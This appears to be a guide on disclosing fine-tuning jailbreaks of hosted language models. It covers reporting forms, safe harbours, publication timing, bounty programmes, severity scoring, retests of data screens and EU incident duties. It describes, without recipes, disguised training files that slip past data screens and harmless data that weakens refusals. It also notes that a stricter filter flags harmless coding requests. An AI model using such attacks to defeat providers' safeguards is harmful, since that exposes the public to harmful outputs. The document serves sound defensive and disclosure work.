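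The forms also omit details that developers need to fix a flaw. A developer has to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and the researcher's location. Claude, for example, has many versions and is available through many products, including Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' software. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only the forms from CERT and Google's vulnerability programme collect information about whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients regard this as essential for deciding what to handle first.

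FLARE-AI is also the name of the form that the team built to replace this duplicated work. It develops ideas from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 disclosure paper that Longpre also led, including a definition of "flaw" that covers both safety problems and security bugs. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For a typical fine-tuning jailbreak found in a test, the answers would be no, yes and no.

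The reporter can then download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests its developer and other relevant recipients. A researcher reporting a fine-tuning attack should check that the list also includes the company that hosted the training job, such as AWS or Microsoft.

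*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a related system in which organisations subscribe to the reports that concern them. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

Adoption of the FLARE-AI reporting form has begun, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and others. Several of these collaborators have committed to connecting their own systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems they ran into.

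Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so the software doesn't store reports by default. They also acknowledge that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems. Sharing reports adds another risk, since each additional recipient of a working attack could leak it. For a fine-tuning attack, the researcher could first send each provider a short warning, then share the training data only with those whose services are affected.

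Researchers who send one report to every provider must also decide when to publish. Suppose three providers need 30, 60 and 150 days to respond to the same attack. Publishing after 90 days would expose the third provider's customers for 60 days. Waiting for the slowest provider would avoid this but let one company hold up publication. A sensible compromise is to set a date at first contact and extend it only for a provider that can show what it is doing and when it will finish.

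### Protecting the researcher

Testing a safeguard usually breaks the terms of service, which forbid the requests that a test has to include. Stanford HAI lists three protections that software security research has and AI safety research lacks: voluntary promises from companies, established norms for disclosure, and a US Justice Department policy on good-faith research. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make these voluntary promises as a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part.

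In the legal promise, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Researchers could otherwise face lawsuits under two US laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. The promise can't protect them from criminal charges, and it offers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed when the paper appeared.

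Under the technical promise, companies would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to keep it. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend.

One objection is that attackers would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. That is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a provider that detects a possible attack has to decide at once whether to stop it. Advance approval suits fine-tuning research because the team knows which jobs it plans to submit. However, the provider should exempt the account only from suspension. If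 it also switched off the data screen or the filters, the success rate would no longer reflect what an ordinary customer could do.

The evidence that researchers need this protection is credible but hard to check. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, but they withhold most details to protect the people involved. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations with people who did such work, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start and could understate the problem.

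After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

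The announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but customers don't have to adopt the framework. The announced commitments don't include an explicit promise to keep accounts open, and HackerOne's general definition of a safe harbour covers only authorisation and protection from legal action. This gap could be serious for fine-tuning researchers, because a team that loses its account also loses the models it has trained there.

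The framework applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Anthropic adopted it and AWS did not, AWS might still take action against a researcher who fine-tuned a Claude model on AWS. Anyone testing a model through a cloud company should therefore get permission from both the cloud company and the model's developer.

### How much to publish

Even with legal protection and a cooperative provider, a team still has to decide how much of the attack to make public.

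| Choice | Defenders | Other researchers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method at once | Every provider can learn of the flaw, but none has time to prepare | Can repeat the attack and compare it with others | Get instructions while the flaw is still open |
| Full method after a delay | Providers that received a warning have time to respond | Can repeat the attack later, perhaps on a changed system | Get instructions that may no longer work |
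| Results without the method | Warned providers get the details, and the rest learn only that a flaw exists | Can check the statistics but can't repeat the attack | Learn that an attack is possible |

Halawi and colleagues defend openness by arguing that the vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that early disclosure makes future models more likely to be safe. The first argument is incomplete, because a flaw nobody knows about does less harm than one with published instructions. The benefit of secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. Researchers seem to find fine-tuning attacks in general quite quickly. Longpre and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 alone on removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and two teams were attacking OpenAI's service with different methods in early 2025. A specific method of evading one company's data screen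 might stay unknown for longer.

Delaying publication helps most when the provider can use the time to respond. If a new filter would stop the attack and takes two months to build, a 90-day delay protects customers with little downside. If the provider has no plan to respond, waiting longer only keeps customers and other companies uninformed.

Delays also make replication harder when a service is about to close. A team that reports a flaw to OpenAI after 8 October 2026 and waits 90 days will publish after 6 January 2027, the day the last customers lose the ability to create training jobs. By then, the main reason to withhold the method would be that it might work on another company's platform.

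Publishing results without methods hinders science. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers who are unsure what they may release sometimes share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which makes the work less reproducible. Yoon and colleagues could test an older attack on the same requests as their own attack only because the older method was public.

But readers can check many of a paper's claims without knowing the attack method. For example, the success rates and the number of requests are enough to spot the likely mistake in Kazdan and colleagues' error margins. Many papers leave out counts of submitted and rejected jobs, results for each model and tests of the judge, although these also give attackers little help.

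For most deliberate attacks, the best policy is to publish the full measurements on a date agreed in advance and withhold the training data for longer. Approved researchers could have the data in the meantime. Findings about accidental damage need different treatment. When Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless public data weakened refusals, customers needed to know so they could test their own models, and there was no secret method to protect.

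### A report in two parts

A team can follow this policy by writing two records, a public one with the statistics and a confidential one with the attack. The public record below is for the invented study of ten training jobs. Suppose that the tests ran from 1 to 12 June 2026, that the base model complied with 6 of the 300 requests, and that the researcher contacted the provider on 15 June.

| Public record | Entry for the invented study |
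|---|---|
| System tested | The developer, the host, the full model name and version, and the filter settings |
| Test dates | 1 to 12 June 2026 |
| Training data | Ten datasets made by one method, each submitted once |
| Training jobs | 10 submitted, 4 rejected before training, 6 accepted (60%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 83%) |
| Test requests | 300 harmful requests, the same for every model, with their source |
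| Counting rule | One answer per request, with each compliant answer counted as a success |
| Judge | Assumed perfect here (a real record gives sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model) |
| Base model | 6 of 300, or 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) |
| Each fine-tuned model | 102, 126, 150, 168, 174 and 180 of 300 |
| Average accepted job | 50% (39% to 61%) |
| Average submitted job | 30% (11% to 49%) |
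| Best model | 60%, chosen and measured on the same requests |
| Harmless fine-tune | Not tested |
| General ability | Not tested |
| Disclosure | Provider told on 15 June, publication agreed for 13 September, no other provider told |

The intervals for the two averages treat each job as one data point. The six accepted jobs have a standard deviation of 10.2 points, which gives their average a standard error of 4.2 points. With so few jobs, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average. The interval for submitted jobs is calculated the same way, except that each rejected job counts as 0%. Both intervals are rough, and neither includes the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

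The two "Not tested" entries show readers that any training might have caused part of the rise from 2% to 50%, and that the most compliant models may no longer give competent answers.

The record also makes it easy to write an accurate abstract: "The provider accepted 6 of 10 training jobs. The resulting models complied with 34% to 60% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 2% for the base model." This is much more informative than "a success rate of up to 60%".

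The confidential record goes to the affected providers and to any coordinator the researcher has chosen.

| Confidential record | Why the provider needs it |
|---|---|
| Training files and settings | To repeat the attack and test a possible fix |
| Job identifiers, times and notices | To find the jobs in its logs and see which checks they passed |
| Test requests and full answers | To confirm the harm and check the judge's decisions |
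| Account, location and route of access | To identify which product and rules applied |
| Versions of the attack that failed | To learn what its safeguards already stop |
| Other platforms tested and companies told | To coordinate its response with theirs |
| Planned publication date and contents | To decide how urgently to act |

Child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material, does not belong in either record, because possessing or sending it can be a crime even when the purpose is to report a flaw. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

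The researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential record, a short code calculated from the record's contents. Even a small change to the record produces a different code, so anyone who later receives it can recalculate the hash and check that the record hasn't changed since the results were published.

An outside reviewer can help when the technical details have to stay private. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning tests that OpenAI had run before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It made 17 recommendations to the company and published an account of the review. METR states at the top of the account that a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for the text, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes. Before signing a similar agreement, researchers should settle with the provider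 that it may ask them to remove details of the attack, but not to change the statistics.

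## How providers receive, check and fix reported attacks

A provider that receives the confidential record can check things no outsider can, such as whether other customers have submitted similar files. But the report first has to reach a team that can act on it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

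### Which reports the large developers accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have reporting channels, but their main bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. In the November 2025 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI explains that model safety problems aren't separate bugs it can fix directly. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google kept the exclusion in the AI bounty it launched in October 2025 but still encourages researchers to report jailbreaks.

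These reasons apply more to some fine-tuning attacks than to others. If a disguised harmful file gets past a data screen, the provider has a specific gap to investigate, but if harmless data weakens a model's refusals, there may be no single error to correct.

Two kinds of programme do accept jailbreaks, one private and one open. OpenAI and Anthropic run private bounties for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on a wide range of requests. Both bounties currently focus on biological threats. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000. Anthropic also has an open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this programme as much more transparent than usual.

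The table also includes the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and the rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty.

| Programme | Date of rules | Jailbreaks accepted | Where to report a jailbreak | Reward for a jailbreak | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | November 2025 | None | Online feedback form | None, with rare awards for academic research | Until OpenAI authorises release, with a target of 90 days |
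| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | 25 March 2026 | None, with possible exceptions for serious flaws | Programme application | Case by case | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | 9 July 2026 | Universal biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Programme application | Up to $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Disclosure Policy | 14 February 2025 | None | Email to user safety team | Not stated | Until Anthropic gives written notice |
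| Anthropic, public bug bounty | 7 May 2026 | None | Email to a newer, dedicated address | Not stated | Until Anthropic gives written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | 16 March 2026 | Universal biological jailbreaks | Programme application | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers resolved flaws |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Running by August 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | HackerOne | None | No agreement, but Anthropic coordinates the timing |
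| Google, AI bounty | October 2025 | None | Feedback tools in its products | None | Not stated |

Fine-tuning attacks fit none of these programmes well. OpenAI's Bio Bounty covers GPT-5.6, but the published fine-tuning attacks targeted older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to its latest model with its current filters, but a customer's fine-tuned copy is a different system.

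OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is more flexible. It may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has a specific remedy, so a gap in a data screen could qualify. OpenAI has paid for a fine-tuning attack before, awarding Kazdan and colleagues $2,000 in 2025.

#### Response times and legal protection

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. Both commitments are in policies that exclude jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports a fine-tuning attack shouldn't count on a reply in that time.

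Providers also differ in the legal protection they offer researchers. OpenAI explicitly extends its safe harbour to research on model issues that follows its rules, even though it won't normally pay for the results. Anthropic promises not to sue people who research vulnerabilities under its policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic does invite people to report jailbreaks, which suggests that it welcomes such research, but this protects researchers less than a promise not to sue would.

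Researchers can still warn other providers despite Anthropic's rule against revealing a flaw to third parties. In the same policy, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected company and says it will never try to restrict reports about similar flaws in other services.

The policy excludes systems that other companies run, so it doesn't cover tests of AWS's fine-tuning service for Claude models.

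#### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers outside private bounties have no safe way to report a biological, chemical or nuclear jailbreak. Both work for organisations that support or carry out jailbreak testing, so they have an interest in better terms. Their claim is too strong, since OpenAI has a form for reports and Anthropic has an email address. But they also say that reports sent without a personal contact often fail to reach the right team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

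Their criticism of non-disclosure agreements is more convincing. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing even a resolved jailbreak without permission. Such terms protect customers until the provider fixes the flaw, but after that they mainly prevent outsiders from checking the fix. A fine-tuning team that intends to publish should therefore report through the ordinary form or email address unless the provider agrees to narrower terms.

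### The UK guidance

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published guidance on such reports. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. The agencies call jailbreaks "safeguard bypasses".

They started from the NCSC's toolkit for software vulnerabilities, as Professional Security reports, and suggested principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. They also drew on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. They warn that companies without the right groundwork might mishandle the reports they receive.

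Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful. Those bounties pay for a narrow set of jailbreaks, but a provider could also run a disclosure programme that accepts every kind, including fine-tuning attacks, without having to pay for each report.

The guidance offers suggested principles, not binding rules. The procedure below applies the usual steps of vulnerability handling to a fine-tuning attack.

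### From acknowledgement to severity

The provider should first confirm that a person has read the report and give the researcher a case number, a contact, and a date for the next update. It should also say whether the researcher may continue testing, because further attempts could otherwise get their account suspended.

The provider then tries to reproduce the attack, ideally with the model version and checks in use when the attack was tested. If the attack works on that earlier system but fails on the current one, a later update may have stopped it. The provider can also use logs of the original job to see whether each check ran, what score it gave the file, and how close the file came to rejection.

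One failed attempt to reproduce an attack isn't enough to dismiss a report. In the invented study from earlier sections, the provider's screen rejected four of ten datasets made by the same method. At that rate, one new dataset has a 40% chance of being rejected, while five independent datasets have about a 1% chance of all being rejected. Training adds more variation, so the provider should also test several of the resulting models.

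#### Judging severity

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a jailbreak is severe. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with industry partners. It adds up scores on four questions:

| Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| How much capability does the attacker gain? | Help that goes beyond the tools the attacker already has |
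| How broad is the gain? | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| How easy is it to turn into an attack? | The attacker needs little time or skill with language models |
| How easy is it to discover? | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total sets the severity level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example when no fix will be available soon, but can't lower it.

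If the attacker gains no new capability, the level is 0, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would be level 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Fine-tuning attacks often work on many kinds of request and can cost only a few dollars, so they would tend to score highly on breadth and ease. But an attack that makes an old hosted model comply with 95% of harmful requests could still be at level 0 if free open-weight models help just as much. An attack with a 20% success rate on a much more capable model could be more serious. Publishing a full method raises an attack's discoverability score, which is zero if a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential.

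The scale covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic calls it a draft. But its approach to capability could work for other kinds of harm, as long as experts in those fields choose the comparison.

#### Searching for related cases

Before changing anything, the provider should look for other uses of the attack. It can search stored training files for similar data, then check who submitted those files and what the resulting models produced. It should also check whether the same data screen protects other models, and warn any cloud companies that sell those models.

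A provider's search for earlier uses of the reported method can change how urgent the case is. A researcher's test may have caused no harm, but an earlier customer may have used the same method for months, which outsiders can't learn from a success rate.

### Why blocking the reported example isn't enough

The quickest response to a bad training file is to reject it. This blocks exact copies, but an attacker can write new examples with the same effect. Even a filter trained on the reported files may learn their wording or format instead of what makes them harmful. A retest therefore needs cases that the fix's developers haven't seen.

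In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it with prompts. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide.

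Anthropic then trained a new filter that, according to Tom's Hardware, blocks the technique reported by Amazon more than 99% of the time. That is good evidence that the filter stops this technique, but the figure doesn't measure how well it blocks unreported ones. Anthropic says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Such testing is more informative about unknown attacks than the 99% figure, especially if the testers tried to defeat the new filter.

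#### A retest with new cases

If the provider in the invented study changes its data screen after receiving the report, it could compare the old and new screens on four sets of files.

| Files tested | Blocked by the old screen | Blocked by the new screen |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 reported files that had passed | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 60 new files made by the same method | 24 of 60 (40%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
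| 60 files made by a different method | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| 2,000 ordinary customer files | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) |

The first row would support a claim that the provider had blocked the reported attack. The second shows a real but far from complete improvement (95% Wilson interval 74% to 92%). The third gives little sign that the change helps against other methods. The fourth shows that three times as many ordinary customers would have a file rejected.

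If accepted models still comply with half of harmful requests, the success rate per submitted job falls from 30% to 7.5%. But an attacker who can submit ten independent files still has an 80% chance that at least one will pass. If the provider stops the account after the first rejection, that chance falls to 15%. Limits on repeated attempts can therefore matter more than another improvement to the screen, though a strict limit would also block customers whose harmless files the screen rejects.

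The provider should also ask people who know how the new screen works to try to defeat it. Testing new files made by the old method shows whether the fix generalises, but an attacker who learns from each rejection may change the method, and no fixed set of test files can cover that.

Even if the data screen rejects every test file, the provider needs 59 independent rejections to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of files made by a method still pass. Outside researchers would struggle to run that many fine-tuning jobs, but a provider testing only its data screen doesn't have to train a model for each file.

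A change elsewhere in the system needs a different retest. If the provider adds safety examples to every customer's training data, it should train several models and measure both their refusals and their accuracy on ordinary tasks. If it adds a filter on answers, it can keep the fine-tuned models that comply with harmful requests and test whether the filter blocks their harmful answers. This test is valuable because a filter can work regardless of how the attacker trained the model.

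### What checks cost ordinary customers

Stricter checks can catch more attacks, but they also block more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are close to harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter it added after Amazon's report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

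*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* reports performance figures for an agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them attacks, to compare the agent's published performance with two hypothetical improvements.

| Change to the auditing agent | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 999 | 5% |
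| It catches every attack | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| It makes one-tenth as many false alarms | 56 | 100 | 36% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves a flag's reliability far more than catching more attacks does. But the provider also cares about the 44 attacks it misses, so it can't choose a check based only on the last column.

The consequences of a flag depend on what the provider does next. If it automatically rejects every flagged job, 999 legitimate customers lose time and perhaps a product. If a person spends half an hour reviewing each flagged job, the reviews take about 530 hours. That may be manageable for a large company, particularly if customers can keep using their existing models in the meantime. The provider could also use the agent only to choose which jobs get a more expensive test, such as training the model and measuring its refusals.

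If a provider explains which examples caused a file to be rejected, a customer can correct the file, but an attacker can use the same information to improve an attack. A provider could reduce this risk by giving detailed explanations only to customers it has verified.

Even if a data screen is accurate on known attacks, it can't detect an attack whose examples are harmless individually but weaken the model together if it judges each example separately. To catch such attacks, the provider has to examine the whole dataset, test the fine-tuned model or monitor its answers.

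### When a provider has to tell the authorities

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

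A laboratory demonstration that harms nobody therefore wouldn't normally count as a reportable incident, even if the model complies with every harmful request. But if the provider searches for related cases and finds that someone has already used the attack and caused serious harm, it would have an incident to report.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

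| Consequence | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A fine-tuning jailbreak isn't a theft of weights, because the customer never receives them. The five-day deadline could still apply if someone used the fine-tuned model in a serious cyberattack.

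Even when a demonstration isn't an incident, the provider can't ignore it. The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks and to assess and reduce those risks. A credible report of a new attack is evidence that providers should include in those assessments. But these duties may not cover the small, cheap models that many customers fine-tune.

### Telling the reporter and the public

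After the retest, the provider should tell the researcher what it changed, how well the change works, and when the researcher can publish. If the provider decides not to fix the flaw, it should say so, because a researcher who is still waiting for a fix may withhold information that would be useful to customers and other providers.

The company often decides whether a reported attack is made public. CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is unlikely to list attacks on hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks and generally doesn't reserve them for problems on its own servers.

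There is much less public evidence on fixes to fine-tuning attacks than on the attacks themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability that Kazdan and colleagues reported, but that doesn't show that either company fixed it. In April 2026, more than a year after OpenAI paid the bounty, Yoon and colleagues used a different attack with harmless data, and GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to 59.1% of requests. OpenAI may have stopped the original attack by then, but any changes it made did not protect GPT-4o against attacks with harmless data in general. Closing the fine-tuning service in January 2027 will prevent new attacks of this kind on OpenAI's platform, but it won't show whether any earlier fix worked.

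Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may say little partly because a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue them for negligence. They propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, rate them by a common standard and alert every affected company. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix the reported flaws. This would make it harder for a company to play down a flaw in its own model, but it would work only if companies agreed to share enough evidence.

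A provider can publish the result of a fix without giving attackers the method. For the invented study, a notice could read: "We changed our data screen on 1 September. In tests on new files made with the reported method, it blocked 51 of 60, up from 24. It also rejected 30 of 2,000 ordinary customer files, up from 10."
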